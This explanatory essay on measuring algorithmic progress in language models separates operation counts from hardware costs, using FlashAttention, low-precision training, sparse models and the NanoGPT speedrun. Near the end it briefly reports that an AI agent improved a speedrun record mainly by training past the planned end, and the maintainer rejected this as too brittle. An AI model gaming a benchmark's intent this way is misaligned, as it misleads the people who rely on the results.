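The transformation is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where the score is harder to change. β2 measures how fast the price falls each year at a fixed score. In their main analysis, the researchers dropped any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a customer who cares about price would not choose it. They found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

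Some of that fall could come from competition, since a company that faces new rivals may cut its profit margin without running its models more efficiently. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several providers usually sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the chips. They then divided the remaining annual fall by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware.

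| Benchmark and models | Yearly fall in price | After dividing by hardware gains | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, best-value models | 5.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 1.7 to 8.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, best-value open models | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, all open models | 1.2-fold | 0.85-fold (a rise) | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| AIME, best-value models | 11.7-fold | 8.2-fold | 3.7 to 18.1 |
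| AIME, best-value open models | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.4 to 7.9 |
| AIME, all open models | 2.7-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.0 to 3.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude from the two rows for best-value open models that algorithmic progress is around 3-fold a year. SWE-bench Verified had too few open models for this calculation. Across all open models on GPQA-Diamond, there is no clear progress once the effect of hardware is removed. The researchers suggest that many developers have other aims, such as fast answers, which a comparison of price and score doesn't capture. The rate also depends on the level of performance. Among all models, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

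The hardware correction is also uncertain. The divisor of 1.43 comes from assuming that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year. But the Epoch AI analysis behind it found that performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year, so the divisor should be 1.3, which raises the remainder to about 3.5. In more recent Epoch AI figures, performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Dividing by 2 would lower the remainder to 2.3, but that probably overcorrects, because the figures describe newly sold chips and providers were still running many older ones.

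### What the remainder contains

Gundlach and colleagues define the 3-fold remainder as a reduction in the operations needed for a task, which is close to the first meaning of algorithmic progress. Their method can't isolate that. The price of running a benchmark is roughly:

price = operations × 1/(R × u) × p × provider's markup

Dividing by hardware gains removes, at best, the changes in R and p that come from better and cheaper chips. The remainder still includes utilization and any markup that competition has not removed. For example, if a provider processes more customers' requests together, its chips spend less time waiting for memory, and the remainder grows even though the number of operations is the same.

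Gains from shorter number formats also stay in the estimate if the provider adopts the formats on chips it already owns. The newer Epoch AI series would leave these gains in even when the formats come with a new chip, because it multiplies each chip's peak rate by the number of bits in the format. A chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit operations gets the same score for both.

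Part of the remainder comes from fewer operations. Gundlach and colleagues say it can include better training data, sparse models and distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of it, because small models improve along with the large ones they learn from.

For the same reason, a rate measured for running models is a poor guide to training them. Distillation makes a good small model cheap to run, but someone first has to train the large model. A developer can also train a smaller model on much more text than usual, which raises the cost of training and lowers the cost of every later answer. In both cases the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls, while total training operations may rise. Nobody has shown that the efficiency of training and the efficiency of running models improve at similar rates for language models. OpenAI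 found that they did for image classifiers, where the computation needed to classify an image at AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, halving every 15 months.

The cost of running a model is the right measure for some questions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips. The number of automated researchers then depends on how much compute each one needs to run. To estimate how fast that requirement falls, Tadepalli relies mainly on the GPQA-Diamond figure of 3.2-fold a year, treating it as a fall in compute although it comes from prices. Because that figure rests on a small set of open models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training, which lowers the central rate to about 2.5-fold a year.

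### When chip rents rise

Cost measures also depend on the market for chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI services had jumped and memory had become scarce, with contract prices for some types heading towards four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

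If the chips in the earlier example were H100s, the same run of 1 million chip-hours would have cost $1.70 million in October and $2.35 million in March. Cost efficiency would have fallen by 28%, even though the code, data and final loss were identical.

A rise in rents can also hide real improvement. If better methods cut the chip-hours needed for a given capability 3-fold a year, the chip-hours would fall by a factor of 1.58 over those five months, but the bill would fall by a factor of only 1.14. Someone who looked only at bills would conclude that progress was about 1.4-fold a year.

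The hardware correction in *The Price of Progress* would not prevent this error. It relies on an Epoch AI series of chip prices at release, adjusted for inflation and including the server, so later changes in rent don't appear. If providers pass higher rents on to customers, algorithmic progress seems to slow. Gundlach and colleagues also excluded cases in which an existing model became more expensive, because in their data this usually happened when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model. In a shortage, the same rule would exclude evidence of rising costs.

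Prices for customers don't have to follow chip rents, however. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's November earnings call, quotes the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that token prices had fallen almost 60% since May. Meanwhile, rents for Nvidia's B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch, and customers were renewing leases on older chips at up to twice the original price. Kress linked the two trends, arguing that cheaper tokens led to much heavier use and so to more demand for chips. If that is right, progress in software can push up the price of chip time. It's unclear how much of the fall in token prices came from software, since newer chips, smaller models and thinner margins would also lower them.

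By late November the shortage may have been easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, though EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that rents for some chips were still rising. Where rents fall, cost efficiency rises again, even without better methods.

### Can a measure that follows the market be algorithmic?

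An obvious objection to measuring algorithmic progress by cost is that an algorithm is a procedure, and a procedure doesn't get worse when memory becomes expensive. Cost efficiency also depends on who is paying. If one developer signed a one-year contract in October 2025 and another signed one in March 2026, they could run identical code on identical chips on the same day, and the second would pay 38% more. It would be odd to say that the first developer had the better algorithm.

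An economist can reply that cost determines who can build a system. A university group with $1 million can't afford the model in the example at first, but it can after any one of the three changes, and it doesn't matter to the group which one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) takes this view of training costs, attributing their fall both to cheaper compute and to algorithms that need less of it. A measure that ignored the rise in rents would give a wrong estimate of how quickly a capability will spread.

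Cost alone doesn't determine who can build or use AI models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that large training runs need talented researchers as well as compute. During the shortage, buyers with enough money couldn't always get chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for a modest cluster of 64 GPUs, half of the providers it asked had sold out. A falling cost for a fixed capability also doesn't give people access to the best models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark was rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

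The economist's reply is a good reason to track cost, but a weak reason to call a drop in cost algorithmic progress. Economists themselves separate productivity from the price of inputs. Bread becomes more expensive when flour does, but that doesn't mean bakers have become less skilled. We can make the same correction here by pricing the old and new runs at the same rent on the same type of chip. The cheaper rent then no longer affects the comparison, while the better learning rule and the better kernels each still halve the bill.

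## Hard cases: attention kernels, 8-bit training, sparse models and faster multiplication

If the chip and its rent stay the same, an innovation can change the cost only through F, the operations needed to reach a given loss, or through R × u, the useful operations each chip performs per second. Many innovations change both, sometimes in opposite directions.

### FlashAttention: more arithmetic in less time

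A transformer's attention step computes a score for every pair of tokens. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and the model uses the weights to average information from the other tokens. For N tokens, the scores form an N × N table, which holds about a million numbers for 1,024 tokens and 16 million for 4,096.

Moving this table takes longer than computing it. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to its arithmetic units. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the A100's main memory holds at least 40 gigabytes and transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, while its fast memory holds about 20 megabytes and transfers roughly 19 terabytes per second. Standard software writes the table of scores to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the weights and then reads those back too, so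 the arithmetic units are idle for much of this time.

The FlashAttention kernel never writes out the full table. It splits the input into blocks that fit in the fast memory and handles one block of scores at a time. Each softmax weight depends on all the scores in its row, so the kernel keeps two running numbers per row, the largest score so far, m, and the sum of e^(score − m) over the scores seen so far. If a new block raises the largest score to m′, the kernel multiplies the old sum by e^(m − m′) and rescales the partial result to match. After the last block, the output equals that of standard attention.

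The backward pass needs the weights again. Standard software has saved them, but FlashAttention recalculates them from the inputs and the numbers it kept for each row, so it does some of the arithmetic twice. Dao and colleagues measured both versions on the attention step of a medium-sized GPT-2, using an A100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
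| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention performs 13% more operations than standard attention but runs 5.7 times faster. Whole training runs speed up less because attention is only part of the work. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 trained three times faster on 1,024-token texts than it did with the baseline software, and BERT-large beat the previous training speed record by 15% on 512-token texts.

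### Required and executed operations

FlashAttention's extra operations come from its implementation, and the model learns exactly as much from each token as before. If F counted everything the chip does, FlashAttention would lower learning efficiency, since the model would use more operations to reach the same loss.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes model FLOPs from hardware FLOPs. Model FLOPs are the operations required for one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the software and the chip, while hardware FLOPs are the operations the chip actually performs. Dividing each count by the time taken and by the chip's peak rate gives model FLOPs utilization (MFU) and hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU).

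The two counts differ most when developers run short of memory. A training run must keep the intermediate values of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them, and for a large model they may not fit. Developers can discard them and run the forward pass again. By the rule of thumb, the chip then executes eight operations per parameter and token, although the model requires only six. In tests on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, this full recomputation raised the time from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds.

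The paper's alternative is to discard only values that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recompute. For GPT-3, this saves 70% of the memory for intermediate values and adds 2.7% to the operations. Together with a better way of splitting layers across chips, it made training about 30% faster than with full recomputation. This would seem to be progress in learning efficiency if we count executed operations, which fall by almost a quarter. But the number of required operations stays the same, so if we count those instead, the whole gain appears as higher MFU.

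Engineers mix up the two counts in practice. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run whose software reported 26% utilization, while an estimate from the chips' own counters gave 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and correcting it raised the reported figure to 33% without making training any faster. Under the 2022 definitions, 26% was the correct figure for MFU, and 33% is HFU. Using the higher figure to calculate F from chip-hours overestimates the required operations by about a quarter.

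To measure learning, F must include only required operations, so that recomputation lowers utilization instead of raising F. Reflection AI follows this convention and excludes recomputation from Beam's 21%. Enskat and Wiesner also favour MFU for comparing runs because it reflects training progress and depends less on how the software handles recomputation.

FlashAttention leaves F unchanged and raises u, but published estimates don't always treat it that way. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) defines the gain from an innovation as the extra compute a model would need to reach the same loss without it. Tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 found a combined gain of about 3.5 from three innovations, including FlashAttention. FlashAttention can't improve the loss a model reaches with a given number of operations, so either the other two innovations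 produced the whole gain or "compute" here partly means chip time.

### Training in 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Shorter formats trade precision for speed, and four bits can represent at most sixteen values. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, explains how training can still work in NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which adjusts the range of available values to fit that block. When the software shortens gradients, the numbers that guide parameter adjustments, it rounds them up or down at random so that the errors cancel on average. The most sensitive parts of the model stay in longer formats.

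Multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as one operation, just like multiplying two 16-bit numbers, although legal rules may weight them differently. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore doesn't change the number of operations in each training step. It can change how much the model learns from the step, because the arithmetic is less precise.

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models mostly in 4 bits on a trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15% of the layers in 16 bits. Compared with training entirely in 16 bits, the final loss was up to 0.81% higher for a sparse model with about 30 billion parameters and up to 1.2% higher for a dense one with 8 billion. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by less than 0.07%, so the gap isn't chance. When they put every layer of the dense model into 4 bits, training broke down after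 about 300 billion tokens. They also found that short tests were a poor guide, since the ranking of different 4-bit recipes settled only well after 150 billion tokens.

The loss of accuracy from 8-bit training is smaller. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its DeepSeek-V3 model mostly in 8 bits. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the relative loss of accuracy was below 0.25% compared with 16-bit training.

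In a direct comparison in Nvidia's report, a model with DeepSeek-V3's design running on 256 GB200 chips processed 4,020 tokens per second per chip in 8-bit training and 3,298 in 16-bit training, so 8-bit training was 22% faster. The gain was also 22% for Qwen3-235B, another sparse model.

The gain is only 22%, although the peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic on these chips is twice the 16-bit rate, partly because matrix multiplication takes less than half of the running time in DeepSeek-V3. If it took exactly half and became twice as fast, the total time would fall to 0.5 + 0.25, or 75%, for a speed-up of 1.33. Converting numbers to the shorter format also takes time. *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports a similar limit for 4-bit attention on B200 chips. The units that multiply matrices are four times faster in 4 bits, but the units that calculate exponentials for softmax are no faster than on the previous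 generation, which limits the overall speed.

The speed-up and the loss gap pull in opposite directions, and a scaling curve allows a rough comparison. Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the transformer has a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093. At a loss of 2.6, which is roughly where that curve puts a run the size of Agrusa and colleagues' sparse model, only 0.7 lies above the floor. Suppose 8-bit training raises the loss by 0.25%. To get back to 2.6, the developer needs a run that would have reached 2.6/1.0025, or 2.5935, in 16 bits:

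extra operations = (0.7 / 0.6935)^(1/0.093) ≈ 1.10

So F rises by about 10%, but the chips perform operations 22% faster. Learning efficiency therefore falls by about a tenth, while cost efficiency rises by about a tenth. The same calculation for a gap of 0.81% gives 39% more operations, so 4-bit training would save chip time only if it were more than 1.39 times as fast as 16-bit training. Agrusa and colleagues did not measure the speed of either.

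These figures are rough because the curve comes from much smaller models, the 0.25% is an upper limit that I have treated as a gap in loss, and the speed-up comes from different chips and a different 8-bit recipe. The result also depends on the capability level. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports on a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Towards the end of training, its loss was slightly higher in 4 bits than in 8 bits, but its benchmark scores were largely unaffected. Measured by those scores, the 4-bit format would reduce learning efficiency very little.

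### Sparse models

Mixture-of-experts models, the usual kind of sparse model, replace some of a transformer's layers with many smaller networks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few highest-scoring ones. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

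Zhao and colleagues report that training the sparse model takes about 250 billion operations per token. A dense model with 72 billion parameters takes 394 billion, and Meta's dense LLaMA 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, takes 2,448 billion. The researchers describe the sparse model's performance as comparable or better.

This apparent tenfold gain in learning efficiency over LLaMA also reflects every other difference between the two models, such as their data. Comparisons that try to isolate sparsity give smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 2 at most, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises this to perhaps 3, because DeepSeek's version has refinements that the estimate left out. F still falls, so sparse models count as progress under the first meaning.

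Sparse models make it harder to keep the chips busy, though. All the experts take up memory, though each token uses only a few, so developers spread them across many GPUs. Tokens must travel to their experts and back. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3 if engineers don't optimize it. The matrices are also smaller, which leaves parts of each chip idle. Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time in the dense LLaMA model but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the GPUs with less popular experts have to wait.

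Suppose a sparse design halves F but lowers utilization from 40% to 25%. The run then takes 0.5 × 40/25, or 80%, of the original chip-hours, so learning efficiency doubles but cost efficiency rises by only 25%. If utilization fell further, the sparse model could cost more to train than the dense one. Good engineering can recover much of the lost utilization, which counts as progress only under the second meaning.

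The router can also be part of this engineering. DeepSeek trained on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, in machines of eight GPUs. Data moved about four times faster within a machine than between machines. Zhao and colleagues therefore grouped the experts by machine and restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. A token crosses the slow network once per machine, and the faster links within the machine carry it to its experts. The rule limits which experts a token can use, so it changes the model, but its purpose is to raise u. If it makes the model slightly worse, DeepSeek has accepted a higher F in exchange for faster training.

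### Latent attention and long inputs

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. The chip has to read it for every new token, so memory usually limits the speed rather than arithmetic.

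Attention normally runs in many parallel copies, called heads, each with its own keys and values. The cache can be shrunk by having all heads share one set, or by having each group of heads share one. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that both methods perform worse than ordinary attention. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead uses a compression learned during training to reduce the keys and values of all heads to one short list of numbers. According to the review, it performs better than ordinary attention with a far smaller cache.

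DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes of cache per token in 16-bit numbers, while LLaMA 3.1 405B, whose heads share keys and values in groups, needs 516. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 9 gigabytes of cache with DeepSeek-V3 and 66 with LLaMA. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so LLaMA's cache for one such text would fill most of a chip's memory, before counting the model's weights.

These changes do little for learning efficiency on short texts. Josephson estimates that sharing one set of keys and values improves training by a factor of 1, meaning no gain. Most of the savings come from running the model, because a smaller cache lets each chip serve more users or handle longer texts. Cost efficiency clearly improves, by an amount that depends on input length.

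Very long inputs cause a deeper problem for both definitions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts latent attention in a separate category of innovations that make long inputs practical, but doesn't estimate the size of the gain. Without such changes, it argues, the memory demands of long texts would push utilization close to zero. If the old method couldn't handle a 100,000-token document at any realistic cost, the ratio of old cost to new is meaningless.

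FlashAttention also has this effect. Its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, not the square of the length, so Dao and colleagues could train on much longer inputs. Their model was the first transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test with inputs of 16,000 tokens, where it scored 61.4%. The gain came from training on longer inputs, since the kernel didn't improve learning on short ones.

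Long texts also make utilization harder to interpret. Reflection AI reports 13.7% utilization for a later stage of Beam's training with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, down from 21%. Its formula omits the operations that compare tokens, which were about 2% of the total in the main stage but grow with the length of the text. Part of the drop may therefore come from leaving these operations out of the count.

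### Exact algorithms with fewer steps

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. The ordinary method for two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. In the late 1960s, the mathematician Volker Strassen found that if each matrix is divided into four blocks, the product can be computed with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight, plus some extra additions. Each of the seven is a smaller matrix multiplication, so the same method can be applied to it again.

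For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, ten rounds of this reduce the multiplications from 8^10 to 7^10, about a quarter of the original number. The extra additions offset part of this reduction, but the total number of operations still falls by about half if the software switches back to the ordinary method for small blocks.

Mathematicians describe such methods by an exponent, which shows how the work grows with n. The exponent is 3 for the ordinary method and about 2.81 for Strassen's. OpenAI proved in autumn 2026 that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, dates the method that achieves it to October 6 and the proof that no method can beat it to November 24. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, which would have made multiplying matrices little more work than writing down their entries, as Maier explains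 in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For very large matrices, doubling n multiplies the work by 8 with the ordinary method, by 7 with Strassen's and by about 4.8 at the new limit.

The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has a similar history. The standard fast method dates from 1965 and takes about n log n operations for n samples. OpenAI published a slightly faster method in October 2026 and settled in November how few operations are needed. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) gives the minimum as about n times the square root of log n. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5.

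Neither result means that the computation will run faster on a chip. An exponent describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size and leaves out constant factors, so the new method might be faster only for matrices far larger than any in a language model. The Fourier result counts weighted sums of two numbers and ignores the time spent moving the numbers around, which was the main bottleneck in attention. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, writes that the standard method is no longer the fastest "in some VERY theoretical sense".

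Even the established fast method can be slow on a GPU. Some language models replace attention with long convolutions, which combine each token with many earlier ones, and compute them with Fourier transforms. Fu, Kumbong and colleagues (2023) found in *FlashFFTConv* that these transforms needed few operations but used the hardware poorly. They made the convolutions up to 7.93 times faster than in standard software by reorganizing the work for the GPU's matrix-multiplication units. Dao and colleagues likewise report that many approximate versions of attention reduced the number of operations without saving time.

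Suppose a developer trained a model with Strassen's method. The model would learn the same from each token, but the chips would execute fewer operations. Whether F falls depends on what "required" means. The rule of thumb, six operations per parameter and token, assumes ordinary multiplication, so under that convention F stays the same. If the new method ran faster, measured utilization would rise, and MFU could in principle exceed 100%, because the chips would execute fewer operations than the formula counts. But if F is the smallest number of operations that produces the result, Strassen's method lowers it.

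The ordinary count is the better convention for comparing training methods, as long as the comparison states it. Learning efficiency is supposed to show how well a training method turns arithmetic into capability. Under the smaller count, faster matrix multiplication would make every method look better by a similar factor, while the ordinary count keeps that gain separate from improvements in training. Taken literally, the first meaning still favours the smaller count, because Strassen's method is better in the same sense as the sorting algorithms on which Hernandez and Brown modelled their measure.

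Some advances affect neither measure. OpenAI's October release also included a faster way to multiply very long whole numbers. It takes slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026) notes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that researchers had widely believed this to be impossible. Neural networks multiply short numbers, so the method does not help with training.

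### The identical-output test

A simple way to sort these cases would be by whether the innovation changes the mathematical result. Barnett (2025) uses this distinction in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* to study how much compute researchers need to develop new methods. Barnett lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and marks 13 that perform mathematically equivalent operations more efficiently. These 13 include FlashAttention, selective recomputation and many ways of splitting a model across chips. Developers can check such methods without a long training run, because the trained model would be the same.

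The test gives the right answer for FlashAttention, which leaves the required operations unchanged. But "identical" has to allow for rounding. Chips round after almost every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. These differences may matter when each number is stored in only a few bits. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes FlashAttention as exact but investigates training failures that involve it.

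Newer kernels are deliberately inexact. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) presents one that is 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4, a recent version for the same chips. Its design includes an approximate formula for exponentials in 16-bit numbers, so it fails a strict test of exactness, although it is the same kind of innovation as FlashAttention. A more practical test would be whether the final loss changes by more than it does between repeated runs. In Agrusa and colleagues' experiments, that variation was less than 0.07%.

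The test puts 8-bit training in the wrong group. Barnett rightly leaves the three 8-bit methods on the list unmarked, because their results differ. But the transformer and DeepSeek's sparse design, which reduce the number of operations a model needs, are also unmarked. A changed result shows only that learning may have changed, for better or worse.

Strassen's method exposes the opposite error. In exact arithmetic, its output is identical to that of standard matrix multiplication, so it would pass the test alongside FlashAttention, even though it reduces the number of operations and FlashAttention increases it. The test detects changes in learning but not changes in the number of steps.

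Barnett's categories don't separate the two meanings either. One of them, "efficiencies", covers techniques that reduce the operations, memory or time a training step needs. It contains seven innovations: the three 8-bit methods, FlashAttention, selective recomputation, an earlier memory-saving version of attention, and a technique for dividing work within a GPU. All seven save memory or time without lowering the number of operations a model requires.

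Classifying an innovation properly means measuring both how many required operations the model needs to reach the target loss and how many of those operations a given chip performs per hour. The table uses the ordinary operation count for matrix multiplication and holds the chip and its rent fixed.

| Innovation | Operations to a given loss | Useful operations per chip-hour | Progress in learning efficiency? | Progress in cost efficiency? |
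|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Unchanged, though the chip executes more | Higher | No | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Slightly higher, perhaps by up to 10% | Higher, by 22% in Nvidia's test | No, a small step back | Yes, by roughly 10% |
| 4-bit training | Higher, perhaps by 39% at a loss gap of 0.81% | Higher if the software exploits the format | No, a larger step back | Only if the speed-up outweighs the extra operations |
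| Sparse models | Lower, perhaps by a factor of 2 or 3 | Lower | Yes | Usually, but by less |
| Latent attention | About the same on short texts | Higher when running the model on long texts | Little or none on short texts | Yes, especially on long texts |
| Strassen's method and its successors | Unchanged by the ordinary count, lower by a literal one | Higher only if the method saves time on the chip | No by the ordinary count, yes by a literal one | Only if it saves time on the chip |

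## How far the two measures differ in practice

An 8-bit recipe or a sparse design can move learning efficiency and cost efficiency in opposite directions, but little can be inferred from one innovation about how the two measures differ over years of progress. Separating them over longer periods requires training runs whose duration and number of operations are both known. Few such runs are public, and the best documented come from a contest.

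### A contest on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using eight H100s. The target loss comes from llm.c, a program Karpathy wrote to reproduce the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants may change the model's design, the training procedure and the software, but not the training text, and the model may use no more than about 124 million parameters per token.

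METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records up to March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) later counted 82 records and a 33-fold speed-up by April.

Fixed hardware makes the cost equation simple. The rent drops out, and R changes only if a contestant switches to another number format:

reduction in training time = reduction in F × gain in delivery efficiency

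Anyone who can estimate F for each record can therefore find the gain in delivery efficiency by division. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach did this for the whole contest. Contestants publish their code, training curves and times but not their operation counts, so Gundlach had the AI systems Claude and Codex estimate the tokens and operations behind each record. Claude also sorted the records by type of innovation, choosing the most representative type when a record combined several. Gundlach spot-checked the results and found them fair, but calls the sorting subjective.

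Training became 31 times faster over the whole contest. Gains that did not come from fewer operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1, which leaves a 28-fold reduction in operations. On a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply become shares that add up, those gains account for about 3% of the speed-up. Changes to the model's design contributed most. In a second track, for a model with 350 million parameters, the gap between time and operations is larger, but Gundlach still considers operations a good guide to training time.

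A rough calculation supports the main finding without relying on the AI estimates. The llm.c run used about 10 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 124 million × 10 billion, or 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. An H100's peak rate is 989 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so eight of them could have performed 2.1 × 10^19 operations in 45 minutes. Utilization was therefore about 35%, and perfect software could have raised it only 2.9-fold. The rest of the 31-fold speed-up, a factor of more than 10, must have come from fewer operations, unless contestants moved much of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 8-bit arithmetic only for the model's output layer.

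But the factor of 1.1 is a net figure. The newer version of PyTorch alone gave a 9% speed-up, and METR attributes a 30% speed-up in another record to FlexAttention, a tool for writing fast attention kernels. Together these exceed 1.1. Some of FlexAttention's gain probably came from fewer operations, because contestants used it to make each token attend to only part of the earlier text. Other records may have lowered utilization by adding steps that GPUs perform inefficiently, as happened with the Evolved Transformer. The AI estimates of operations could also be wrong by more than a factor of 1.1.

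### What the contest leaves out

The contest started late, when the llm.c program already had FlashAttention and fused kernels. Gundlach suggests that delivery gains may have been important earlier, but that little room was left for them by 2024.

The speedrun also uses only eight GPUs, all in one machine, so contestants never face the traffic between machines that slows large clusters. Much of the delivery work at leading developers deals with that problem, and the speedrun does not measure it.

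Some of the savings in operations may also be specific to the contest. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that certain innovations are unlikely to work in larger models. METR had AI agents try to improve on the record from March 2026, and one of them gained 0.55%, mainly by training past the planned end until the loss reached the target. The contest's maintainer rejected this as too brittle. Other contributions have worked in larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models that were trained with Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that first appeared in the speedrun. Gundlach also finds similar, though slightly smaller, gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Still, if some of the 28-fold reduction works only in the contest, the contest understates the relative importance of delivery.

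Delivery may matter more in future records because the runs now take less than 90 seconds, and loading data and preparing kernels take up a growing share of the measured time as training gets shorter. One of METR's agents found a 0.4% gain just by reorganizing how the program loads its text. Gundlach therefore recommends tracking operations and tokens instead of time.

The annual rate implied by the 28-fold reduction depends on the starting date. Over the contest's 22 months, it is about 6-fold a year. But contestants began with a model much like GPT-2, from 2019, and METR found that most early records applied or adapted known techniques. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives 1.61-fold a year. This rate excludes gains from better training data, because the contest fixes the text.

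### Whitfill's larger estimate for delivery

In an earlier estimate, Parker Whitfill, who had pointed out the possible bias in the 2024 study, found a much larger role for delivery. According to METR's account of the estimate, training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware between the original GPT-2 and the 2026 speedrun, including gains from FlashAttention and 16-bit arithmetic.

According to METR, Whitfill and Gundlach both find that learning efficiency grew by 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year. Over seven years, that makes 27-fold to 41-fold. What remains of Whitfill's total is:

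gain in delivery efficiency = 707/41 to 707/27 ≈ 17 to 26

On a logarithmic scale, delivery would then account for 43–50% of the speed-up. This fits with Gundlach, who describes the other gains in Whitfill's work as substantial but smaller than those from fewer operations. METR puts Gundlach's own total at about a 75-fold reduction in cost, and the same division leaves a factor of only 1.8 to 2.8.

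The two researchers agree about learning, but their estimates of the rest differ almost tenfold. Much of the gap is probably due to how they treat hardware. Whitfill's comparison keeps the chip fixed, so a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic counts as better use of that chip. Someone who compares a real run from 2019 with a real run today would usually rate each chip by its 16-bit peak and count any improvement in that peak as better hardware. The same saving can therefore count as better use of the chip or as better hardware, depending on the comparison.

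### GPT-2 for $672

OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters and cost $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019. In 2024, Karpathy spent $672 to train a model that did equally well on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. The cost fell about 74-fold from $50,000, and Gundlach splits this fall into three parts.

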